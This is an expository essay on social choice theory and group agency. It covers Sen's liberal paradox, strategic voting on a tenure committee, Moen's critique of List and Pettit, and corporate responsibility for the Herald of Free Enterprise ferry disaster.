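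Empathy is also demanding. In Sen's version with one copy, anyone who defers must rank "Lewd reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Prude reads" last, so Prude would have to move his least preferred outcome to the top of his list.

Tolerance is a weaker requirement. A tolerant member's judgments are compatible with whatever the others decide within their own fields, so the member has no judgment on those questions. Prude could want not to read the book and have no view on whether Lewd reads it. He would also have to give up the link, because someone who wants the link and doesn't want to read is committed to wanting Lewd not to read. By Theorem 4, one tolerant member is enough, provided the members' rights don't conflict by themselves.

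This theorem allows members to leave questions open, and the society must be able to do so too. Suppose Prude can't decide whether to read and wants only the link. He is still tolerant, since the link is compatible with either choice by Lewd. The society accepts "Lewd reads" because Lewd accepts it, and the link because both members accept it. Together these imply that Prude reads, but the society can't accept that conclusion, because Prude is decisive on his own reading and hasn't accepted it.

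Dietrich and List offer two ways to make the society's judgments complete. The society could require members to make up their minds within their own fields. Or it could make members only positively decisive, which means it must follow the judgments they make but may fill in the ones they leave open. The second option would let the society decide that Prude reads the book while he is still undecided, which goes against the spirit of a liberal right.

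A society cannot count on having a deferential or tolerant member. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this is a particular problem for republicans such as Pettit. Republican freedom is formally very similar to minimal liberalism and so runs into a version of Sen's paradox, but a republican can't easily escape it by assuming people have suitable attitudes. The example of the kindly master suggests why, since Lewd still depends on Prude's goodwill if he can read only because Prude happens to be tolerant.

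### Disconnected rights

A rights system is disconnected if no question in one member's rights set is conditionally dependent on a question in another's. By Theorem 5, some rule respects both the rights and the unanimity principle for every profile if and only if the rights are disconnected. This condition does not depend on anyone's attitudes. The rule works in the same way as the one for the emissions expert and the translator.

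In the two-copy case, only the link connects the two rights. If the society took the link off the agenda, two independent questions would remain and each man could settle his own. But both men would still want Lewd not to read alone, and the society would be ignoring what they want. Leaving out the connecting question is more attractive when nobody cares much about it, as when it connects Lewd's reading to Prude's breakfast. But such cases are rare, as Dietrich and List said of independent spheres in general.

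Herzberg (2014), in *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity?*, considers two similar remedies for groups that combine probabilities. One is to exclude profiles in which rights could conflict, and the other is to choose an agenda whose questions do not all depend on one another.

### Letting rights overrule unanimity

If nobody gives way and the rights are connected, the society has to weaken either the rights or the unanimity principle. In 1976 Sen proposed weakening unanimity. In Suzumura's reconstruction, the proposal separates what people prefer from what they want the society to count. Sen calls a person liberal if she wants the society to count only those of her preferences that are compatible with what others prefer in matters covered by their own rights.

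In the one-copy case, the two rights put "Lewd reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Prude reads" last. Prude's own ranking agrees with this order only in placing "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". A liberal Prude asks the society to count only that preference. Only Lewd then wants the shared preference for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads" to count, so the society may disregard it and give Lewd the book. Suzumura proves that one liberal member is enough if the rights do not conflict with one another.

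This is easier for Prude than empathy, because he keeps all his preferences. He would still rather read the book himself than have Lewd read it, but he doesn't want society to act on that preference.

The society might also discount the shared preference without Prude's consent, because of the motives behind it. Dietrich and List compare judgments that disregard other people's rights to what Julian Blau called "meddlesome" preferences. Lewd's pleasure in offending Prude and Prude's concern for Lewd's morals both look meddlesome. But the conflict can arise without such motives. Suppose two friends are training for a race. Each would rather sleep in, whatever the other does, but both prefer getting up early together to both sleeping in. If each decides when to get up, both sleep in, although they would both prefer to get up early together. Neither is meddling, so their motives give no reason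 to set their shared preference aside.

### Rights that give way

The friends would do better if they could bind themselves to get up. In 1974 Allan Gibbard proposed a system that allows this kind of exchange. In *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, Karni calls it a system of alienable rights and reports that it is compatible with the Pareto principle. Suzumura quotes Gibbard's view that people's rights are theirs "to use or to bargain away".

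Prude has a good reason to give up his right in the one-copy case. He would use it to get "nobody reads" instead of "Prude reads". But if nobody is reading the book, Lewd will use his right and read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. If Prude waives his right, the society can rank "Prude reads" first, "Lewd reads" second and "nobody reads" last. This ranking respects Lewd's right and the two men's shared preference.

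The bargain may be hard to enforce. Once they have agreed, Prude would rather leave the book unread, and if he does, Lewd would rather read it himself. They must either trust each other or let somebody check that Prude is reading, which intrudes on the choice the right was meant to protect.

According to Dietrich and List, Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees suggested in 2003 that other considerations may sometimes override a right, and that how strong these must be depends on the right and the context. Making Prude read a book he detests might require a much stronger reason than keeping a book from Lewd. Suzumura proves that rights are also compatible with the Pareto principle if people may exercise them only within the limits of John Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to the worst-off. To apply this principle, the society would have to compare how well off Lewd and Prude are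 under each outcome.

Hillinger and Lapham, two critics of Sen's theorem, held that there is no general presumption in favour of free choice when a person's choice affects the welfare of others. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, answered that their kind of liberalism protects an action only as long as nobody objects to it, and called it an "empty box". It never conflicts with the Pareto principle because it demands nothing beyond that principle.

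His answer does not count against a right that only a unanimous preference can override. Such a right protects Lewd's reading even if everyone else in the country objects, because the preference is not unanimous unless Lewd shares it.

### Does a right give control over outcomes?

So far a right has meant decisiveness, but Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) object that many rights do not work this way. They imagine a conformist and a non-conformist who each own a white shirt and a blue one. They dress without knowing each other's preferences or choice, and rank the results as follows, with the conformist's shirt named first:

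| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformist | white, white | blue, blue | blue, white | white, blue |
| Non-conformist | blue, white | white, blue | white, white | blue, blue |

Suppose both are cautious and choose the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. The conformist then wears blue and the non-conformist wears white. The conformist would have preferred both to wear white, which differs from the actual result only in the colour of his own shirt. If he is decisive between those two outcomes, the society has violated his right. Yet he chose his shirt freely, so he seems to have no grounds for complaint.

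Gibbard discovered a paradox that does not depend on unanimity. Suppose each man is decisive between all outcomes that differ only in his own shirt. The conformist wants to match and the non-conformist wants to differ, so in every outcome one of them would rather have worn his other shirt. Every outcome therefore violates one man's decisiveness.

Gaertner and colleagues propose representing rights with a game form, which consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. A right is then the freedom to choose any permitted strategy, together with other people's duty to avoid forbidden ones. For example, the conformist has a right to choose his shirt, but no right to any particular combination of shirts.

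This account fits the two-copy case well. Prude can wait to see whether Lewd reads the book and, if he does, read it too, as Prude would then want to. Both men exercise their rights and the link holds. The contradiction arose because the society treated Prude's wish not to read as final regardless of what Lewd did.

Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, point out that the case with one copy is a problem of allocation, since two people can't each decide independently to read the same copy. Suppose a librarian who knows their preferences offers the book to one of them and, if he declines, to the other. If Prude gets the first offer, he knows that Lewd will accept if he declines, so he takes the book. He chose freely, but a society that gave him Sen's right could not have chosen this outcome while "nobody reads" was available. If Lewd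 gets the first offer, he knows that Prude would decline, so he takes the book, and both wish that Prude had read it instead.

Game forms therefore do not remove the conflict between rights and unanimity, because people who freely exercise their rights can still reach one outcome when they all prefer another. Like the grandmother who sets the terms of the family's vote, the librarian also decides who reads the book by choosing whom to ask first.

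Another reply is that a right can matter even when its holder makes no choice. Gaertner and colleagues accept Sen's point that a Hindu may have a right to cremation by Hindu rites, although he can't arrange it once he is dead and someone else has to act on what he would have chosen. They think their account can allow for this, but it then depends on what the person would have wanted as well as on his actions.

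Pattanaik and Xu add that game forms leave out motives. An employer may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but religious freedom forbids dismissing someone for being a Muslim. The action is the same in both cases, so you can't state the difference by listing permitted actions.

They also show that a weaker form of decisiveness avoids the trouble with the shirts, provided people know what the options are. It gives a person the final say between two outcomes only when no others are available. Lewd could then insist on reading if the only alternative were that nobody reads, but his right would not apply when all three outcomes were possible. The weaker form also avoids Sen's paradox, but the society could no longer base all its choices on one consistent ranking.

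The objection is strongest when people act for themselves, as when they get dressed or read. It has less force when a group must adopt a single judgment and leaves part of it to one member, as the climate panel does, because that member's authority consists in being decisive on a question.

### Liberal rights and expert rights

Lewd and Prude could know everything about each other and the book and still not know whether the society should put their rights above the preference they share. Dietrich and List say that for liberal rights this choice is ultimately normative and depends on how much weight one gives to individual liberty compared with democratic principles such as unanimity.

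For expert rights, as on the climate panel, the choice is partly about accuracy, because emissions either exceed the threshold or they don't. Some normative questions remain, such as whether missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

The ways out also work differently for the two kinds of right. An emissions expert has good reason to defer to the modellers on the link, since their judgment is evidence that it holds, but Lewd's desire to read is not evidence that Prude should want him to. Bargaining, though, suits liberal rights much better. Prude may trade away his right not to read if he thinks the exchange worthwhile, but an emissions expert who changed a finding in return for a modeller's support would be misleading the panel.

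A single right can rest on both grounds. In the workers' company, Worker C might claim the final say on whether C can bear the loss of pay, both because C knows C's finances best and because the money is C's. Evidence that C is bad at budgeting would weaken the first reason but not the second.

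## A tenure committee whose members vote strategically

So far, we have assumed that members tell their group what they really think. But they may get a result they prefer by misstating their views, and List and Pettit's incentive-compatibility desideratum requires a design that still works when they do this. A university committee deciding on tenure, the right to a permanent academic post, shows how hard this requirement is to meet.

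Under the university's rule, candidates deserve tenure if and only if they are good at both teaching and research. The three members hold these views about a candidate:

| | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The committee uses the premise-based procedure, so it votes on teaching and research and lets the rule settle tenure. If everyone votes sincerely, the candidate gets tenure. Member 2 thinks this is a mistake but can't defeat the finding on research, which Members 1 and 3 both support. Member 2 can, however, defeat the finding on teaching:

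| | Member 2 votes sincerely | Member 2 votes against both |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 2 for, 1 against | 1 for, 2 against |
| Research | 2 for, 1 against | 2 for, 1 against |
| Tenure | granted | refused |

Member 3 could get the same result by voting against research. For a member who cares only about refusing tenure, voting against both premises is never worse than voting sincerely and sometimes better, so neither member needs to know what the other will do. If both vote this way, the committee finds the candidate bad at both teaching and research, although two of its three members think the teaching is good and two think the research is good.

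A single member can change the decision on tenure in this way in only six of the 64 possible profiles, the same six in which the three judges' majority judgments were inconsistent. In a larger committee, one insincere vote may not be enough. If nine members divide evenly among the three views in the first table, both premises pass by six votes to three, and two members must misreport their views on the same premise to defeat it.

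### Which rules members can manipulate

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation*, separate the opportunity to manipulate a rule from the incentive to do so. A rule is manipulable if, in some profile, a member disagrees with the group on a proposition but could bring the group to the member's view by submitting a different judgment set while everyone else's stays the same. This definition does not depend on what members want, so Member 2 has an opportunity to manipulate the decision on tenure even if Member 2 would never use it.

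Dietrich and List prove that a rule with universal domain is immune to manipulation exactly when it is monotonic and satisfies the independence condition from the contract case. A rule is monotonic if extra support never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

Such rules are immune to strategic voting. If only votes on teaching affect the finding on teaching, a member can influence it only by voting differently on teaching, and under a monotonic rule, voting against their own view never helps get the committee to adopt it.

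Conversely, if a rule is not independent, there are two profiles between which no member's view on tenure differs, yet the group grants tenure in one and refuses it in the other. We can turn the first profile into the second by replacing one member's judgment set at a time. At some step the group's decision must flip, even though the member whose set was replaced has the same view on tenure before and after. Either before or after that step, the member disagrees with the group's decision and could get the preferred one by submitting the other set. If a rule is not monotonic, a member can sometimes get a proposition accepted by voting against it.

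Majority voting on every proposition is therefore immune to manipulation, but it can produce contradictions. A vote on tenure alone is immune too, but it leaves the committee without a view on teaching or research. Under the premise-based procedure, members can manipulate the result on tenure but not the results on the two premises. The sequential and distance-based rules that the workers' company considered also break independence, so members can manipulate them.

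Dietrich and List point out in their later work that strategic voting also threatens groups whose questions have more than two answers. Suppose the members score the candidate's teaching at 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. If the committee takes the average, which is 6, the harshest member can lower it to 5 by reporting 0. If it takes the median, which is 7, that member can change the result only by reporting a score above 7, which would raise it.

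### The impossibility result and its scope

Only a dictatorship avoids all these drawbacks on the tenure agenda. Dietrich and List prove this for rules that satisfy universal domain, collective rationality and responsiveness. Responsiveness requires that the group accept each proposition not settled by logic alone in some profile and not in another. The result holds for every agenda on which chains of reasoning lead from any proposition to any other, as they do with rankings.

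It resembles a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s about elections with three or more possible winners. If a voting rule picks a single winner for every possible combination of voters' preferences, and never rewards a voter for misreporting theirs, it is a dictatorship.

The tenure agenda has the necessary chains only because Dietrich and List let members judge the university's rule as well as the candidate. In standard logic, someone who rejects the rule and thinks the candidate is a bad teacher must accept that the candidate deserves tenure. This odd inference leads from a negative judgment to a positive one, which was not possible in the contract case. Dietrich and List acknowledge in a note that the impossibility also disappears if one reads the rule as a claim about what would follow in other circumstances.

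A committee that takes the rule as given, as most presumably must, can therefore require unanimity, like the court that required three votes for any finding. It would find the teaching good, the research good or tenure deserved only if all three members agreed, and otherwise find the opposite. Member 2 could then stop the appointment by voting honestly against the research, and would have no reason to lie about the teaching. The drawback is again that any member can block any candidate.

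Otherwise, the remedies that the workers' company considered for contradictions also prevent manipulation. The committee can leave questions open by requiring large enough majorities, or use majority voting when it can count on its members to be unidimensionally aligned.

### Reasons and outcomes

Whether members use an opportunity to vote strategically depends on what they want the group to conclude, which may differ from what they believe. Dietrich and List imagine an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming. The owner may still want the group to deny this if agreeing would lead to higher taxes on emissions.

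A rule is strategy-proof for a given kind of preference if members with such preferences never do better by misreporting their judgments. Two kinds of preference matter most for the committee. Outcome-oriented members care only that the tenure decision matches their own view, while reason-oriented members care only that the findings on teaching and research match theirs.

If all members are reason-oriented, the premise-based procedure is strategy-proof, because lying about teaching can only move the finding on teaching away from what the member believes. If all are outcome-oriented, those who favour tenure vote for both premises and those who oppose it vote against both, so each premise gets as many votes as tenure would have got in a direct vote. Dietrich and List conclude that premise-based and conclusion-based voting are then strategically equivalent, though theorists usually treat them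 as opposites.

Strategic voting is a problem for people who recommend the premise-based procedure on the grounds that it bases decisions on shared reasons. The committee still announces reasons, but outcome-oriented members have chosen them to fit the decision. According to Dietrich and List, supporters of deliberative democracy often expect members to care about reasons, while economists usually expect them to care about outcomes. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer varies with the setting. Members have more reason to care about the findings if these have their own consequences, such as setting precedents for later candidates.

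In *Group agency*, List and Pettit discuss two remedies. One is to choose a procedure that suits the propositions members already care about. This works only if members care about the same propositions, and if those can serve as the premises or as the conclusion. The other is to change what members care about, perhaps by building a culture that approves of honest voting and disapproves of strategic voting. According to Moen, List and Pettit admit that it is hard to see how to do this. He says that members would have to know one another's real views, want one another's approval, and receive it for voting honestly. He doubts the last condition most, because strategic voting often gives the majority what it wants. Members 2 and 3 both want to refuse tenure, so neither has much reason to reproach the other.

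### Moen's argument against group agents

List and Pettit think a group agent's attitudes can't be reduced to those of its members. Two committees whose members hold identical views may reach opposite decisions because their procedures differ, so the members' views alone don't explain the decision. Moen replies that this argument overlooks how members respond to the procedure. He finds that the premise-based, conclusion-based and distance-based procedures all lead the committee to grant tenure if its members are reason-oriented and to refuse it if they are outcome-oriented. He infers that the members' preferences determine the committee's attitudes, so treating the committee as an agent hides the real explanation.

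Dietrich and List's equivalence result supports Moen's claim about outcome-oriented members, but his claim about reason-oriented members is less secure. Suppose a committee votes only on tenure and, when it refuses, records that the candidate is good at neither teaching nor research. Member 2 most wants the committee not to endorse the research, and Member 3 most wants it not to endorse the teaching. Both vote honestly against tenure, and each gets the finding they care about most. Under the premise-based procedure, neither can defeat the unwelcome finding by changing only their own vote, so the candidate gets tenure unless they trade votes. The two procedures can therefore produce different results even when the members' beliefs and aims are the same. To get his result here, Moen would have to assume that each member cares more about the premise they accept than about the one they reject.

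Even where Moen is right about the outcome, his explanation has to include the procedure. Member 2 votes "no" on good teaching only because the committee derives its decision from the premises. In his later paper, Moen treats procedures as part of the members' social environment. An individualist can consistently do this, but then the members' attitudes explain the committee's decision only together with facts about how the committee works, as List and Pettit also hold.

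### If members vote sincerely

In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen accepts that his argument depends on strategic voting. If members preferred honesty for its own sake, the committee's attitudes would depend on its procedure, and one would have to treat the committee as an agent to understand it. He objects that List and Pettit give no good reason to expect such honesty.

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, extends the argument to sincere votes. Members 2 and 3 know that they could have voted otherwise. If they vote honestly on the premises and the committee grants tenure, Moen concludes that they cared more about one of the premises than about tenure. On this reading, the members remain in control whether or not they misreport anything.

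The extension makes the theory harder to test. Member 2 might vote honestly because of a concern for the finding on teaching, because lying seems wrong, or because lying never occurred to Member 2. If every honest vote counts as evidence of a suitable preference, no pattern of votes could count against the theory. Changing the procedure could help distinguish these explanations. An outcome-oriented member who votes against good teaching under the premise-based procedure should stop if the committee also takes a separate, binding vote on tenure, while an honest member should vote for good teaching in both cases. Moen argues from what members could do and have reason to do, and doesn't offer evidence of this kind.

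Moen also overstates how widely the 2007 theorem applies. He presents it as covering any agenda of connected propositions, and illustrates his argument with *p*, "if *p* then *q*", and *q*. Dietrich and List name this agenda as one on which their conditions may allow a rule without a dictator. For example, a group could accept *p* only if all its members do, and accept *q* and "if *p* then *q*" if at least one member does. This rule never produces a contradiction and nobody can manipulate it, although it is too lopsided for most groups to want.

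His point about agenda-setting is stronger because it doesn't depend on insincere voting. A chairperson who knows the members' views can get tenure refused by having the committee vote only on tenure, or granted by having it vote on the two premises instead. But the chairperson has less power if the university fixes the procedure before anyone knows who the candidates are. Strategic voting also limits this power, as Moen notes. If Members 2 and 3 care only about the outcome, the candidate fails whichever procedure the chairperson chooses.

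### Manipulation and the group's agency

Suppose Members 2 and 3 vote strategically. The committee then refuses tenure, gives reasons, writes to the candidate and defends its decision if the candidate appeals. It has a view of the candidate and the goal of appointing people who meet the university's standard, and it acts on both. Moen grants that the committee's judgments are still consistent but denies that it controls how it forms them. If agency requires only the three conditions that List and Pettit set out, manipulation affects which attitudes the committee has but does not stop it from being an agent.

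Moen's further argument does challenge the group's agency. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them rationally. This works only if the system's beliefs are mostly true. List and Pettit call members the group's "eyes and ears", but members who vote strategically may deliberately give the group false information.

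He imagines a three-member political party that must decide whether to support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. It will support them if it accepts three premises: that emissions cause global warming, that cutting them will not harm the economy, and that cutting them will not intolerably restrict individual liberty. All three members believe the first premise. But one thinks the cuts would harm the economy and another thinks they would restrict liberty too much, so both oppose the policy. To make sure it fails, they vote against every premise. The party therefore denies that emissions cause warming, although every member believes they do.

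Moen argues that we can't make sense of this error from the intentional stance. People also have false beliefs, but misleading or hard-to-obtain evidence usually explains them. The party's evidence was plain, and only its members' motives explain why it ignored that evidence.

The example shows a real danger, but the two members go further than they need to. Both deny the evidence on warming, when either could have defeated the policy alone by voting against the one other premise he or she accepts. They deny the evidence only because they don't know how the others will vote, so more open discussion beforehand might have prevented this error. A single false belief also doesn't remove agency. Pettit's robot is still an agent when odd lighting misleads it about where a cup is, and people sometimes deny plain facts because they dislike what follows from them. Moen would need to show that strategic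 voting makes a group's beliefs false so often that we can no longer predict its behaviour from them. This may be true of some groups, but he doesn't show that it is true of groups in general.

Manipulation is a more direct threat to the epistemic desideratum. Once the party has denied that emissions cause warming, anyone who relies on its record to draft a policy on sea defences will start from a falsehood. The tenure committee may likewise have to explain why it gave a teaching prize to someone it had judged a bad teacher.

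### What "irreducible" can mean

List and Pettit write that observers have "little chance" of tracking what a group agent is disposed to do if they think only about individuals. Critics writing in *Synthese* in 2021 distinguish two readings of this claim. On the first, learning enough about the members is too difficult in practice. The critics consider this true but uninteresting, because more time and access would solve the problem. On the second, nobody could explain the group's behaviour through its members even in principle. This would be a striking claim, but they think the impossibility theorem does not establish it.

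In their reconstruction, the argument relies on the premise that a group is reducible to its members only if it satisfies systematicity. They reject this premise, citing interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the International Accounting Standards Board or its predecessor. In 1995 the predecessor had three years to produce a set of core standards. If it failed, the international body of stock-market regulators would not endorse any of its standards. To save time, the predecessor copied an American standard on financial instruments almost word for word. Whatever the members thought of the standard's individual parts, they approved it because they feared for the organisation's survival. The decision therefore broke systematicity, yet the beliefs and fears of individuals explain it completely.

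The critics conclude that reducibility depends on what one includes in the description of an individual. A list of members' judgments may not explain what the group does, but a description that also includes their motives, bargains and personalities might. The same is true of the tenure committee, where Member 2's belief about the candidate's teaching does not explain the vote against it, but Member 2's wish to refuse tenure does. The critics add that a group's decision may be explainable afterwards even if nobody could have predicted it. They allow that irreducible group agents might exist, but want evidence that any actual group is one.

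List and Pettit could accept much of this, because they describe the autonomy of group agents as epistemological and hold that members' attitudes determine the group's. The critics' stronger reading may therefore go beyond what List and Pettit meant. But the more modest reading supports only the claim that thinking of a group as an agent is often more practical, and "irreducible" is a misleading word for that.

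Pettit defends a stronger position in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), which appeared before Moen's two papers but opposes the view he later took. Pettit denies that groups that can form and act on attitudes of their own are fictions of any of these three kinds. An expressive fiction is a figure of speech, as when people say that a company "wants" something and mean that its members do. A pragmatic fiction is one in which people treat a group as an agent because some person or body speaks for it. A theoretical fiction is a simplification that helps with prediction, as when scholars of international relations model a country as a single agent deciding how much to spend on defence.

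Moen replies that group agency can be a useful fiction in all three senses. He appeals to a principle he says List and Pettit share, that one should attribute no more mentality to a system than one needs to explain its behaviour. According to Moen, Pettit rejects the theoretical fiction because he holds that a system one can successfully interpret as an agent is an agent, so its agency is not fictional. Moen notes that List has since taken the more cautious view that successful interpretation is only good evidence of agency.

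List and Pettit also compare a group's members to the neurons in a brain. Different combinations of members' views can give a group the same attitude, just as different arrangements of neurons can give a person the same belief. Moen answers that neurons do not anticipate one another's behaviour or misreport anything to get their way. This difference matters to anyone designing a committee, because its members may try to defeat the design. But it does not settle whether the committee is an agent, since List and Pettit's three conditions all allow an agent's parts to have aims of their own. If the candidate appeals, the university has to defend the committee's finding that the teaching was bad, even though only the motives of Members 2 and 3 explain how the committee reached it.

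## A ferry company and its employees

When a group's decision does serious harm, people may want the group to defend the decision and also take the blame for it. They may not be satisfied with blaming the members who made the decision or carried it out. But an agent is to blame only for what it controls, and it is not obvious what a group controls that its members do not. Pettit examines this question through the case of a company whose ship sank.

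### How the ship sank

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized just outside the harbour. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), puts the number of deaths at 193, five more than could be confirmed at the time of the official report.

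Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, found fault on the ship and ashore. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer did not make sure they were closed. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and the company's standing orders told captains to assume the ship was ready unless someone reported a problem. Managers had turned down captains' requests for a warning light. The inquiry concluded that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. The company's lawyer had already said at the hearings that the company took full responsibility, according to *Ferry Owners Take Blame for Disaster, Admit Errors* in the Los Angeles Times.

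Yet List (2019) points out in *Group Responsibility* that nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. He quotes a commentator who attributed this to the law's insistence on first finding a liable individual.

### Blame beyond the members

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit argues that holding a company responsible isn't redundant even when some of its members are already responsible for their own parts, because members may have excuses that the company lacks. The captain of the Herald could say that he followed the company's orders, and a manager could say that each decision ashore looked harmless at the time. The company can't use the captain's excuse, because it gave the orders.

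But a shortage of individual blame does not prove that the company is to blame for the rest. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly. Nobody is responsible for those injuries. Someone who thinks that only individuals can be responsible could likewise say that nobody bears any blame for the ferry disaster beyond what the crew and managers deserve. Defenders of corporate responsibility therefore have to show that the company itself is fit to be held responsible.

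List sets three conditions for this, adapted from Pettit's. The agent must be able to make judgments about right and wrong and act on them, it must have access to the relevant information, and it must have the freedom and control that its choices require. He sees no reason in principle why a company or a sophisticated robot could not meet the first. A company can also find out about the risks of its operations at least as well as a person can. He calls the third trickier.

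Companies act only through people. Szigeti notes in *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control* that Pettit himself says members do everything a group does, and do it intentionally. If the captain and crew control what they do when a ferry sails, the company seems to have nothing left to control. But if the company controls what they do, they seem to lose their own control, and with it their share of the blame. Moen, who wants to explain groups without group agents, could accept that only the individuals are in control. Pettit, however, wants to hold the company responsible in addition to its employees.

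### Programming for an act

List and Pettit's solution draws on a general theory of explanation that Pettit developed with Frank Jackson. Suppose water boils in a closed glass flask and the flask cracks. One molecule, or a small cluster, breaks the glass. But boiling water contains so many fast molecules that if this one had not broken the flask, another would have. Jackson and Pettit call the molecule causally efficacious because it does the breaking. They call the boiling causally relevant because it "programs for" the crack by ensuring that some molecule will cause it.

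A group programs for an act in a similar way. It adopts a goal, policy or judgment, such as that its ships should leave on time, and divides the work so that if one member fails to do a task, another will step in. A member then performs the act. The group controls whether the act takes place, since it would have taken place whoever was on duty, while the member controls whether he or she is the one to do it, and how. A captain who refuses to sail is responsible for that choice, but a company with relief captains will still get its ship to sea.

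The analogy shows that two explanations of the same event need not compete. Someone who knew only the path of the molecule would not know that the flask was going to crack anyway, and someone who knew only that the water was boiling could not say which molecule broke it. The analogy also requires no mysterious group force, because the state of the molecules fixes the temperature, just as members' attitudes fix the group's attitudes. It does not show that a group is to blame for what it programs for, since boiling water programs for the crack without being to blame for it.

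The Herald is an awkward example of programming, because the fatal error was a failure to act. The company had arranged for punctual departures but had not ensured that someone else would close the doors if the assistant boatswain didn't. Still, the disaster did not depend on one unreliable crew. According to the inquiry's report, a sister ship had left Dover with its doors open in 1983, after its own assistant boatswain fell asleep.

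### Szigeti's objection

Szigeti grants that a company's arrangements help explain what its employees do, but he denies that this makes the company responsible. On his definition, an agent controls an outcome if it is up to the agent whether the outcome happens. He thinks responsibility requires causal influence on the outcome, and by Pettit's own account the program has none. It provides information about what would have happened if this employee had not acted, but Szigeti considers this irrelevant to the company's responsibility for what did happen.

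He compares programming with criminal profiling. Suppose people with a certain psychological and social profile are so likely to commit a crime that if one of them doesn't, the next probably will. The profile then programs for the crime, but holding the profile responsible would be a category mistake, because a profile is only a statistic.

Szigeti rejects the reply that a company writes its own orders, whereas nobody writes a profile. He answers that some members write the company's orders, so the problem moves from the captain's decision to the managers'. He adds that employees are free to refuse. If one refuses and another steps in, the second also chooses freely, and the program predicted that choice but did not bring it about.

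The point about refusal overlooks the influence that standing orders, rotas and the threat of dismissal have on people, which statistics do not have. If the Herald's captain had been under orders to wait for a report that the doors were shut, he would probably have waited. The company's arrangements therefore cause what its employees do, in the ordinary sense of "cause". But anyone who gives this reply must drop the claim that programming is not causal, and must still answer Szigeti's point about who writes the orders.

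### Causal control and its cost

Szigeti then considers whether a group could have causal control. On a counterfactual account of causation, an effect happens if its cause does, and would not have happened otherwise. Groups can meet this test. If inflation falls when a central bank raises interest rates, and would not have fallen otherwise, the bank's decision caused the fall.

But the bank's officials may fail the same test. Many combinations of their opinions would have led to the same interest rate, so if the actual combination had not occurred, another might have had the same effect. List and Peter Menzies argue that in such cases the higher-level fact (the bank's decision) is the cause and the exact lower-level combination is not. Szigeti infers that when a group has causal control, its members don't, so blame shifts from them to the group. If the group and its members both pass the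 test, he argues, the group has no causal role beyond theirs, and there is no basis for blaming it separately.

This argument has a gap, because a single member can pass the test even when the particular combination of votes fails it. Suppose three directors vote two to one against fitting a warning light. The exact combination of votes was not essential, because the proposal would also have failed if all three had voted against it. But either of the two opponents could have changed the result by voting the other way. The company and an individual director can therefore both have causal control.

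Szigeti's argument also applies only to people whose attitudes make up the company's decision. The assistant boatswain's sleep was not part of any decision by the company. His sleep and the lack of a reliable check were separate causes that combined to produce the disaster.

If all three directors vote against the light, none of them could have changed the result alone. List recognises that, under a simple difference-making test, none of them would then be responsible. He suggests counting a contribution if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the result. Two votes are enough to defeat the proposal but one is not, so each director's vote is a necessary part of a sufficient pair, and all three directors meet this condition for responsibility.

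List now bases the company's control on difference-making, which he calls "subtly different" from the solution in *Group agency*. The company controls an action if its own intentional state, produced by its decision-making structure, makes the difference to whether the action occurs. This avoids Szigeti's objection to non-causal control. List also argues that the company's responsibility cannot always be divided among its members. A court that votes on the premises of a verdict, rather than on the verdict itself, may find a defendant liable even though every judge thinks the defendant is not, just as the workers' company made a sacrifice that all its workers opposed. If only the judges who supported a verdict were responsible for it, nobody would be responsible in such a case.

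Individuals can still be responsible for their own roles. List distinguishes people who carry out the group's acts, people who authorise them and people who design the organisation. In the ferry company these would include the crew, the directors and whoever wrote the standing orders. He also proposes that companies in high-stakes businesses, such as ferries, should have to show that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible before they receive a licence. Fines might encourage licensed companies to maintain those procedures, although shareholders, employees or customers would end up paying.

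### Positive and negative control over goals

We can ask whether a company has moral duties at all before asking whether it is to blame. Niels de Haan (2023), in *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, argues that an agent has duties only if it has enough positive and negative control over its goals. Positive control is the general ability to form and revise one's goals in light of moral reasons, and to act on them. An agent has full negative control if nobody else can arbitrarily and decisively interfere when it forms or revises its goals.

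De Haan illustrates negative control with John, a man whose brain contains a device that lets a neuroscientist block any change in his intentions. John plans a boat trip, notices that the boat is leaking oil and tries to change his mind, but the neuroscientist stops him. The oil spreads and threatens the fish in the lake. John decides to catch as many as he can and move them to a pond, but while fetching another boat he finds a pump that could clean up all the oil. This time the neuroscientist lets him change his plan, and he saves the fish. De Haan thinks it would still be unfair to hold John to moral duties, because it is up to the neuroscientist whether John responds to moral reasons. John is in the same position as the slave with a kindly master.

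Groups without a decision procedure have a similar problem. Suppose 1,500 people are rioting, and 1,000 of them decide to stop and clean up while the other 500 continue. De Haan argues that the mob has lost two thirds of its members rather than changed its goal, because a commitment to rioting held it together. Any substantial minority can therefore prevent the mob from changing its goal, although nobody gave the minority that authority.

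Organised groups can avoid this because their members have accepted a procedure that can change what the group does without everyone having to agree again. The ferry company's board could have ordered every ship to wait for a report on its doors. A captain might have disobeyed the order, but he could not have kept the old policy in force.

### Can members' control coexist with the group's?

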